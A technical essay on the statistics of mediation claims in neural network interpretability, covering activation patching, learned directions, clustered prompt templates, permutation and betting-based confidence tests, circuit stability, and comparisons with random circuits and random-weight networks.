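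Tanyel and Ayvaz made the comparison with the whole activation systematically. They show that, as long as the output responds roughly linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. If θ is the angle between the direction in which the activation changes and the direction in which the output depends on it, the largest effect of any single direction, as a multiple of the whole, is

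½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This ratio is 1 when the two directions coincide and grows without limit as the angle between them approaches 90°. Just before the output, in tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which allows an effect up to 3.3 times that of the whole activation. With its usual training objective, which keeps improving as the probability of the other prompt's answer rises, DAS reached a median of 1.6 to 3.0 times the whole activation's effect, depending on the model. When DAS was trained instead to match the effect of changing the whole prompt, it came within a median of 3% of that effect.

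In six models with up to 1 billion parameters, replacing the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one movie review, replacing the whole activation at the verb produced 9% of the total effect, while replacing the learned direction produced 86%. Much of the excess arose because the patch increased the last word's attention to the patched position.

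Testing the effect for significance against zero does not protect against this problem, and neither does using new prompts, because the excess is a real and repeatable effect of the patch. On the indirect object task with two names, the excess persisted on held-out templates in all 13 cases. The useful null hypothesis is that the learned direction has no larger effect than the whole component on the same prompt pairs, which can be tested directly on the paired differences.

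### A test for any weighted combination

Biologists meet the same geometry when they measure thousands of proteins and ask whether any weighted sum of them mediates an effect. He (2026), in *Learning the Optimal Composite Mediator*, derives the weights that make the estimated product of the two links as large as possible. Let φ be the angle between the list of the exposure's effects on the mediators and the list of the mediators' effects on the outcome, after allowing for correlations between mediators. The best weights point halfway between the two lists, and the product is proportional to

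(1 + cos φ)/2

At a right angle, this is still half its maximum, which is the diagonal from the first example. In He's simulations, the best combination had an average indirect effect of 0.86 to 1.41 when the two lists were unrelated and 0.80 to 1.16 when they were identical. The size of the best combination's effect is therefore almost useless as evidence of mediation.

He's test uses the angle instead. If one list is really zero, its estimate is pure noise and points in a random direction. With p mediators and many observations, the statistic

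T = cos φ · √(p − 1) / √(1 − cos² φ)

then follows a t-distribution with p − 1 degrees of freedom, however long the other list is. This deals with the composite null hypothesis neatly. With both lists at zero, the test rejected in 4.8% to 5.5% of simulated datasets, compared with at most 0.3% for the vector version of the joint significance test, which requires a significant F-test for each list. The next table gives the power of both when one of the mediators has an effect of 0.20 on each side and there are 200 observations.

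| Candidate mediators | He's test | Joint F-tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 84% | 66% |
| 40 | 72% | 29% |
| 80 | 45% | 3% |

More data does not always help He's test, because T settles at a value that depends only on the true angle and p. For a head with 64 numbers, the test will accept however many prompts there are, unless the cosine of that angle exceeds about 0.24 in absolute value. At a right angle, T settles at zero.

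That last result is a failure by He's definition. The null hypothesis is that no combination mediates, which requires at least one list to be entirely zero, so two nonzero lists at right angles don't qualify. For a network, however, the result is correct. The numerator of the cosine is proportional to the sum of the products of the two links over all mediators. In a linear model, patching the whole component measures that same sum, so the test finds nothing when the component as a whole carries no effect.

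He applied the method to 2,916 proteins in 38,383 people to see whether the proteins carry the effect of age on dementia. The cosine was only 0.107, but with so many proteins this gives a p-value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁹. In people held back from the fitting, the best combination of proteins had an indirect effect equal to 157% of the total effect of age, so the rest of the effect must run in the opposite direction, as with the diagonal's −0.5.

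### Estimating both links from the same prompts

The matching rule of Miles and Chambaz is exact only if the estimates of a and b are independent. In a regression, the two estimates are uncorrelated if the outcome equation is correct, because the estimate of a depends only on X and M, and the estimate of b is correct on average whatever values X and M take. This argument does not apply when a researcher measures both links by intervening on each prompt and then averages across prompts. If prompts with an unusually large first link also tend to have a large second link, a sample with too many such prompts raises both averages, so the two estimates are correlated.

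Suppose a researcher measures how far the pronoun moves a neuron in 400 prompts, and how far the score moves when steering adds 20 units to the neuron. Depending on word order, both measurements are +1 in half of all possible prompts and −1 in the other half, so both average zero. The score responds only to large movements of the neuron, so the 1-unit movement caused by the pronoun does not change the score, and the neuron mediates nothing. If the sample contains 208 prompts of the first kind and 192 of the second, both sample averages are 0.04 with a standard error of 0.05, so T_a and T_b are both 0.8. The joint test accepts the null hypothesis of no mediation, but the matching rule rejects it, as it would for any sample, because two equal statistics always fall in the same band.

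(If the score did respond to small movements in proportion, the neuron would mediate in every prompt, through the covariance between the links. The rejection would then be right by luck.)

Perfect correlation is the extreme case. The table gives the false rejection rates at the 5% level, calculated from the normal distribution, when both effects are zero.

| Correlation between T_a and T_b | Joint significance | Matching bands |
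| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Moderate correlation between the estimates causes little trouble. The nearly similar test of van Garderen and van Giersbergen has the same weakness, because it also rejects along the diagonals. When T_a = T_b, it rejects whenever their shared value is more than 0.1 from zero, which happens 92% of the time.

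The remedy is to estimate a on one set of prompts and b on another. But if both expected statistics are 3 with all 400 prompts, splitting the prompts in half cuts the power of the joint test from 72% to 32%, which is far more than the matching rule can recover. Unless fresh prompts are very easy to get, it is better to use the joint test on all the prompts, since it is valid under any correlation.

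### The prompt determines the activation

Suppose that long sentences raise a head's activation and also raise the score by another route, while the head itself has no influence on the score. Let X be the pronoun and L the sentence length in suitable units, so that the activation is M = X + L and the score is Y = L. Regressing M on X gives a coefficient a of about 1, and regressing Y on X and M gives a coefficient b of exactly 1 for M and a direct effect of −1 for X. The second regression fits perfectly because the network has no measurement noise, yet the estimated indirect effect, ab, is about 1 when the true value is 0.

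The usual advice is to add the confounder to the regression. Here the regression then can't estimate b, because M is the exact sum of two other variables in it. Observed activations have this problem in general. The prompt completely determines the activation, so controlling for everything about the prompt leaves no variation in the activation. A regression can estimate b only from prompt features that it leaves out. Some of these may affect the output only through the component and so not bias the estimate, but the data can't show which ones they are.

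Randomly choosing the pronoun doesn't help either, because the link from mediator to outcome can still be confounded. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (Kim, 2026) makes this point about randomised treatments in general. Its method lets a researcher vary the assumed correlation between the two error terms and see how the estimated effects change. That correlation is 1 in the sentence-length example, but a researcher who can patch the network doesn't need to guess it. Overwriting the head's activation while keeping the sentence the same leaves the score at L, so the measured effect is zero.

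### Activations that no prompt produces

Patching can also put a network into a state that no input would produce, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. For example, suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, and one prompt gives (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate from the first prompt with the second coordinate from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates will eventually do this for natural activations of any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

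They also found that three common methods shift activations away from natural ones: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with its reconstruction from learned features, and DAS. Patching an entire head with its activation from another prompt inserts a natural activation, but later layers receive the sum of that activation and the bypass. This sum combines two different prompts, so it may not be natural.

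Whether this shift matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues call a shift harmless if it lies in directions that have no effect on later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs do not. In the second case, the output changes as expected but through those pathways, so a direct test would be correct about the patched network but misleading about how the network normally works.

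Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how to detect this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' answers there did not change. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off after each intervention to see which successes depended on them.

On a task about gendered pronouns, distance from the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at distinguishing successes through a hidden pathway from genuine ones. The distance was larger for the hidden-pathway success only 21% to 46% of the time. A better check confines each later neuron to the range of values seen when ordinary prompts lead to the same answer, then measures how much the model's preference for that answer weakens. This ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82% to 100% of the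 time when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their natural range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models.

The results for DAS agree with those of Tanyel and Ayvaz. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with the more visible kinds of hidden pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. So a procedure that searches for a large effect will use an unnatural pathway if one is available.

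The problem looks much smaller in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, at about 30% on subject–verb agreement, but only for a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had prevented from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The 0.8% figure may be an underestimate, because the check is weak when each neuron stays in range, but it is still fairly reassuring about ordinary patching.

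### Seventeen templates are not 2,873 sentences

Even a correct measurement on each prompt needs a correct standard error. The usual formula assumes that prompts are independent, and those of Vig and colleagues, with 17 templates and 169 professions, are not. Suppose the indirect effects of two sentences with the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average is then larger than the usual formula implies by a factor of

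1 + (169 − 1) × 0.1 = 17.8

The 2,873 sentences carry as much information as about 161 independent ones, and the true standard error is 4.2 times the reported one. If the average effect is zero, a direct test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis 64% of the time.

The two-part tests are conservative, but not enough to make up for this. When both effects are zero and their estimates are independent, the joint test would reject 41% of the time instead of 0.25%. Even a correlation of 0.01 within templates raises the error rate in this case to about 5%, so the test could easily be too lenient in practice despite seeming too strict in theory.

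A simple correction is to average the effects within each template and apply the t-test to the 17 averages, with a cutoff of 2.12. Clustered standard errors do much the same in a regression. They add up the errors within each template before squaring, which accounts for the correlation between them, but they tend to be too small with as few as 17 clusters. Each profession also appears once in every template, so a careful analysis would cluster by both template and profession. A more precise estimate requires more templates, because adding professions hardly helps. With a within-template correlation of 0.1, going from 169 professions to infinitely many would reduce the standard error by less than 3%.

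Tanyel and Ayvaz take one step in this direction. Most prompt pairs in their test sets appear twice, the second time with the two prompts swapped, and they compute intervals by resampling each pair together with its swapped copy. This still treats pairs from the same template as independent. They also report that the excess of learned directions often disappears on test pairs with a different construction or template, which suggests that templates matter a lot. Splitting prompts between a and b requires the same care, since two sets that share templates are not independent.

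### Rare effects and errors of unknown shape

Non-normal effects are usually a smaller worry, because the average of a few hundred independent values is close to normal even if the values are not. The exception is a component that matters on only a few prompts, such as one that responds to a single name. Suppose a head raises the score by 9.9 on one prompt in a hundred and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest, so its average effect is zero. A sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare ones, in which case the head lowers the score on every prompt sampled. With 400 prompts, the t-test still wrongly rejects the null hypothesis of zero average effect about 9% of the time, nearly always because the sample has too few rare prompts. A histogram of the effects would show the rare large values unless the sample contains none.

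Least squares regression treats all errors of the same size alike. Kim's method instead estimates the distribution of the errors from the residuals and uses it to weight the observations. This gives more precise estimates of both links if the errors are skewed or have two peaks, but not if they are normal. The method allows for interaction, so it covers both the noising and the denoising effect. In simulations with skewed, two-part error distributions, it had markedly more power than least squares to detect a weak indirect effect.

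It relaxes only the assumption of normality. It still requires independent observations, errors with the same spread for every prompt, and no confounding between the mediator and the outcome. Repeated templates violate independence, and sentence length may be a confounder.

The method also does not help when a and b are both zero. For the denoising effect, Kim's formula for the reduction in variance has two terms, one for each regression. The reduction from the mediator's errors is multiplied by b², and the reduction from the output's errors by a², so both terms are zero in this case. Kim notes that the method's normal intervals do not apply here.

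## Resampling and random baselines: the significance tests now used on network components

As of early December 2026, no known published study applies the Sobel test, the joint significance test or any of their corrected versions, including the pooled genome-wide methods, to neural network components. Interpretability researchers use other significance tests. They test whether patched effects differ from zero, compare heads and circuits with random ones, and repeat whole analyses on resampled prompts or on networks with random weights. These comparisons have different null hypotheses, so "significant" means different things in different studies.

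### How a patching study chooses its heads

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied how language models pick up a rule from examples. Each prompt lists triples of arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model has to complete the last triple. Wessel patched every attention head on 200 prompt pairs, then used a permutation test from earlier work by Yang and colleagues to decide which heads matter:

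1. For each prompt pair, toss a coin. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of that pair's effects.
2. Average the effects for each head and record the largest average among all the heads.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and find the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.
4. Call a head significant if its real average is above that value.

If a head's effects are equally likely to be positive or negative, reversing their signs at random doesn't change their distribution, so the real average should look like the averages computed after random reversals. This is a version of the direct test, so it doesn't involve the composite null hypothesis.

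Comparing every head with the largest shuffled average corrects for multiple testing. If no head has an effect, the chance of flagging any is 5%. The correction also allows for heads that vary together, because all of a pair's effects change sign together. The Bonferroni correction does not account for this dependence and can be stricter than necessary. Like the t-test, the procedure assumes that prompt pairs are independent. That is plausible here because the words are random, but if the prompts came from a few templates, one coin toss would have to set the sign for all pairs from the same template.

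Under this procedure, one head with very large effects raises the cutoff for all the others. With ten examples in the prompt, head 0 in layer 14 of Gemma 2-2B has an average effect of 9.02. Randomly reversing the signs of 200 effects with that average gives shuffled averages with a standard deviation of at least 9.02/√200 = 0.64. If the test pools all 200 pairs, this head alone puts the cutoff at 1.645 × 0.64 = 1.05 or higher. A head with an effect of 0.9 on every pair would then not count as significant. Dividing each average by its standard error before taking the maximum would avoid this.

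Other studies select heads differently. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) combines the heads that pass a significance screen with those that make the largest direct contributions to the output (the top 20 on one task). Taking the top 20 always gives 20 heads, even in a model where none of them matters.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a 95% interval for each head in the indirect object circuit, using 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its average. The average can still be significant, because with 1,000 pairs, an average one third the size of the standard deviation is about 10 standard errors from zero. But an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average has 95% coverage only for a head the reader picked in advance. A reader who picks the most striking of all 144 heads needs 3.58 standard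 errors for the same coverage.

### Averages over a stated population

Asiaee treats a patching score as an average over two populations, one of prompts and one of interventions, and argues that researchers should state both. The choice of interventions can change results substantially. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified an image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer, then tested whether the simplified and original networks still agreed after some of these units took their values from another image. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% when the chance was 50%.

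For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's formula gives the half-width of the confidence interval for n prompt pairs as

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted error rate, here 0.05. To get a half-width of 0.05, the researcher needs

n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8

or 738 prompt pairs. An interval based on the normal distribution needs at most 385, so avoiding the assumption of normality roughly doubles the cost. Correcting for a search through 144 heads means dividing δ by 144, which raises the number from 738 to 1,732.

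The figure of 738 holds only if the researcher chooses it in advance. Many people instead check the result periodically and stop once it is convincing. With an ordinary 5% test of an effect that is zero, checking after every 100 prompts up to 1,000 gives a false positive about 19% of the time. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true average. The simplest kind spreads the 5% error rate, δ, over all possible sample sizes, allowing 6δ/(π²n²) at size n. It needs 4,172 prompt pairs to reach a half-width of 0.05.

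A more efficient kind uses imaginary bets. For each possible value m of the true average, start with 1 unit of money and bet on whether the next score will be above or below m. Each score multiplies the money by

1 + λ(score − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval consists of the values of m for which the money has stayed below 20.

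Suppose every score is 0.97. Betting against an average of 0.90 with λ = 0.5 multiplies the money by 1.035 each time, so it passes 20 after 88 scores. Asiaee's results with real circuits are similar. Restoring 13 heads of the indirect object circuit recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average, and the betting method needed 102 prompt pairs to show that the true average is at least 90%, while the simpler confidence sequence needed 1,875.

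Across Asiaee's experiments, betting usually gave a 10-fold to 30-fold saving. A saving this large depends on the scores varying little. If a patch restored the behaviour fully on half of the prompts and not at all on the rest, the scores would vary as much as possible and betting would save far less.

These experiments test against a minimum-effect null hypothesis, but the result applies only to the chosen heads. Restoring just three heads also recovered 96.4%, and the interval doesn't show how much another three would have recovered.

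### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the results depend on the sample of prompts. They computed the exact noising effect of each edge (a connection from one component to another) in GPT-2 small on every prompt pair. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and with attribution patching it often exceeded the mean.

They conclude that finding stable circuits from a limited sample is statistically precarious. Variation between prompts doesn't establish this by itself. After 100 prompts, an edge's mean score is 20 standard errors from zero if its standard deviation is half the mean, and 10 if the two are equal, so neither mean is hard to estimate. But a circuit is produced by selecting edges, and edges with similar scores can easily swap places near the cutoff.

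The circuits changed a lot from one sample of prompts to another. The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, extracted a circuit from each, and measured the overlap of each pair of circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks, which is about the overlap of two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges (14/26 = 0.54).

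The average overlap between circuits from different bootstrap samples was 0.56, but it varied widely by model and task. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the later-year task it was 0.33, while for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement every sample gave the same circuit. That was the only one of eight combinations to reach 0.8, which the researchers tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. New datasets for the same tasks gave an average overlap of 0.79. This is odd because bootstrap samples are meant to stand in for new datasets, and it means that 0.56 may exaggerate how much a circuit would change with new prompts.

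Low overlap also doesn't prove that circuits work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of copying a sequence, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised for word frequency, but edges found with one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the method distinguished them.

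Neither paper's overlap figure is a test of mediation, because a high overlap would not refute any null hypothesis. A method that always returned the first 20 edges in alphabetical order would have an overlap of 1.

### Heads against other heads

Many patching studies include a few random heads as a control. Wessel patched 16 significant heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with none, which raised accuracy on the ABA rule from 1% to 56%. Patching the same number of random heads from outside the circuit gave 0.5%, a difference so large that it hardly needs a significance test.

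*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) makes a similar comparison in models that process images and text. Ablating the three heads with the strongest influence on relational reasoning lowered accuracy on a set of visual puzzles more than ablating three random heads did. A comparison with one random set is weak evidence. If the chosen heads mattered no more than random ones, ablating them would still lower accuracy more than ablating one random set half the time. The chance that it would lower accuracy more than each of 19 random sets is 5%.

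Control heads can also show that zero is the wrong baseline. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), ablating one attention head made a quantity harder to predict from the model's output, and four later heads seemed to receive that head's signal. To measure how much of the damage passes through those four, the researchers repeated the ablation with them frozen at their normal outputs, and did the same with four control heads. The table shows the share of the damage that freezing prevented, for the fifth of the data most affected by dust.

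| Frozen heads | Share of the damage prevented | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four candidate mediators | 0.030 | −0.006 to 0.064 |
| Four control heads | −0.041 | −0.051 to −0.032 |

The candidate heads show no significant mediation when tested against zero, while the control heads have a significant negative share. Freezing a head evidently disturbs the computation even if the head mediates nothing. The candidates prevent about 7 percentage points more of the damage than the controls do, and the two intervals don't overlap. The baseline comes from only one random set of four control heads, and another set might have given a different one. The paper's conclusion holds either way, because even 7% is far from most of the effect.

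### Circuits against random circuits

The most developed set of tests for circuits comes from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested two circuits that the Tracr compiler had written into a network and four that researchers had found in trained networks. Of those four, the indirect object and later-year circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits are in small transformers. The induction circuit repeats earlier text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

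Three of the tests take an ideal circuit as the null hypothesis:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit alone and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues allow anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the score of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter more than a useless one. To see what removing a useless edge does, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its edges, 1,000 to 10,000 times. A circuit edge counts as unnecessary if the data show that removing it changes the score more than 90% or fewer of these random removals do. The test includes a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

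| Circuit | Share of prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr (both) | identical outputs | passes | passes (1.000) | passes |
| Induction | 3% | fails | passes (0.669) | passes |
| Indirect object | 24% | fails | fails (0.01) | fails |
| Later year | 7% | fails | fails (0.000) | fails |
| Docstring | 10% | fails | fails (0.01) | disputed |

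The paper's main text counts the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that the circuit fails the minimality test, with fewer than half of its edges differing significantly from the random ones.

A circuit passes these tests if the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so a small dataset makes passing easier, whereas in a test of mediation it makes the claim harder to support. The induction dataset has only 40 sequences. On the independence test, the induction circuit's measured dependence is 0.001, the same to three decimals as for the indirect object and docstring circuits, which fail. The induction circuit may therefore pass partly because the test has low power. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

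In their other two tests, the circuit passes only if it does better than random circuits. In the sufficiency test, the researchers draw 100 random circuits and compare how closely these and the proposed circuit reproduce the full model's scores. The null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit beats fewer than 90% of all such random circuits. The researchers reject it at the 5% level if the circuit beats at least 96 of the 100.

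All four circuits from trained networks pass against random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the two from GPT-2 small still pass at 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even a large random circuit can easily lack an edge the behaviour needs. If the behaviour needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%, the circuit has all 20 only 12% of the time.

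The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with that from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits pass if the random circuits come from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit fails if the random circuits can include edges of the circuit being tested. For both GPT-2 circuits, corrupting the circuit did more damage than corrupting the entire model, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same for the indirect object heads. When Shi and colleagues set activations to zero instead, removing the circuit did not do more damage than removing the entire model, so the result depends partly on the kind of ablation.

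A circuit can pass a test against random circuits and still contain unnecessary edges. About half of the edges in the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit can be removed with little change in how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

### Trained networks against random ones

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. They had deliberately not corrected for multiple testing, to show that skipping the correction can produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about neural networks, using a network with random weights in place of the salmon. If a method finds a convincing explanation in a network that has learned nothing, finding one in a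 trained network is weak evidence.

Their test works as follows:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and compute a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour.
2. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture and new random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each copy, including any training or searching, and compute the same score.
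4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, add 1, and divide by B + 1. This is the p-value.

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained network too. Under the null hypothesis, it is another draw from the same distribution as the B random networks, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks (apart from ties). The test is valid for any B, but the p-value can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), so significance at the 5% level requires at least 19 random networks.

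Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues applied the test to probes on BERT, a 2018 language model. Probes at every layer could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. Information about the words survives a pass through random layers, so a probe can recover it even if the network has not learned to compute anything.

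They also tested whether a small language model encodes where places are. They kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each word, and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings already predicted latitude and longitude fairly well (R² of about 0.45), and R² fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers predicted location significantly better than the random ones.

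A probe tests only a, the effect of the input on the component, but the same problem applies to mediation as a whole. In a network with random weights, changing *he* to *she* alters nearly every later activation, and nearly every activation alters the output. Most components therefore have a nonzero indirect effect, ab, which a direct test would detect given enough prompts. Rejecting ab = 0 does not show that training produced the mechanism. One example is the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in a layer with randomised weights.

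Applying the test to patching would require choosing the score carefully. A random network doesn't perform the behaviour, so its total effect is small, and a trained head would easily score higher than a random one on the raw scale. Dividing by the total effect makes the comparison fairer, but the ratio becomes unstable when the total effect is close to zero.

Testing many heads also requires many random networks if each head has its own p-value. With 144 heads and a Bonferroni correction, reaching the 5% level takes at least 2,879 random networks. Only 19 are needed if each head is instead compared with the highest-scoring head in each random network, as Wessel does with shuffled signs.

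### When the null hypotheses disagree

A rejection leaves different possibilities open depending on the comparison.

| Null hypothesis | What may still be true after a rejection |
| --- | --- |
| The average indirect effect is zero | The effect is too small to matter, or equally large in an untrained network |
| The component or circuit does no more than a random one from the same network | Its effect is small, but most of the others do nothing |
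| The score is no higher than in networks with random weights | Many other components of the trained network do just as much |

For example, a head might have an average noising effect of 0.06, which is 2% of a total effect of 3.0. If the standard deviation is 0.4 over 1,600 prompts, the standard error is 0.01 and the test statistic is 6, so the head mediates some of the behaviour. If 50 of the other 143 heads have an effect at least as large, the p-value against random heads is 51/144, or 0.35. If the head in the same position carries at least 2% of the total effect in only 2 of 99 random networks, the p-value against random networks is 0.03. All three results are correct. The head carries a little of the total effect, probably in part because of training, but its effect is not unusual among the network's heads.

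Backup heads show the opposite pattern. If either of two heads, P and Q, is enough to produce the full score, a noising test of P does not reject the hypothesis of no mediation, because Q still produces the full score. But if the model has 144 heads and only these two contribute to the behaviour, a circuit consisting only of P reproduces the model perfectly, while a random one-head circuit does so only if it contains P or Q, a 1.4% chance. P therefore easily passes the test against random circuits. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues use a similar example to show that the data can't identify one correct circuit, because P alone, Q alone and the pair all reproduce the behaviour equally well.

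The results for P disagree because they come from different interventions. The sufficiency test corrupts everything outside the circuit, which for a single head is close to denoising, and P has its full effect under denoising. Using more prompts or a stricter significance level would not resolve the disagreement. A researcher who ran the partial necessity test instead would find that removing P does no more damage than removing a random head, which agrees with the noising result.
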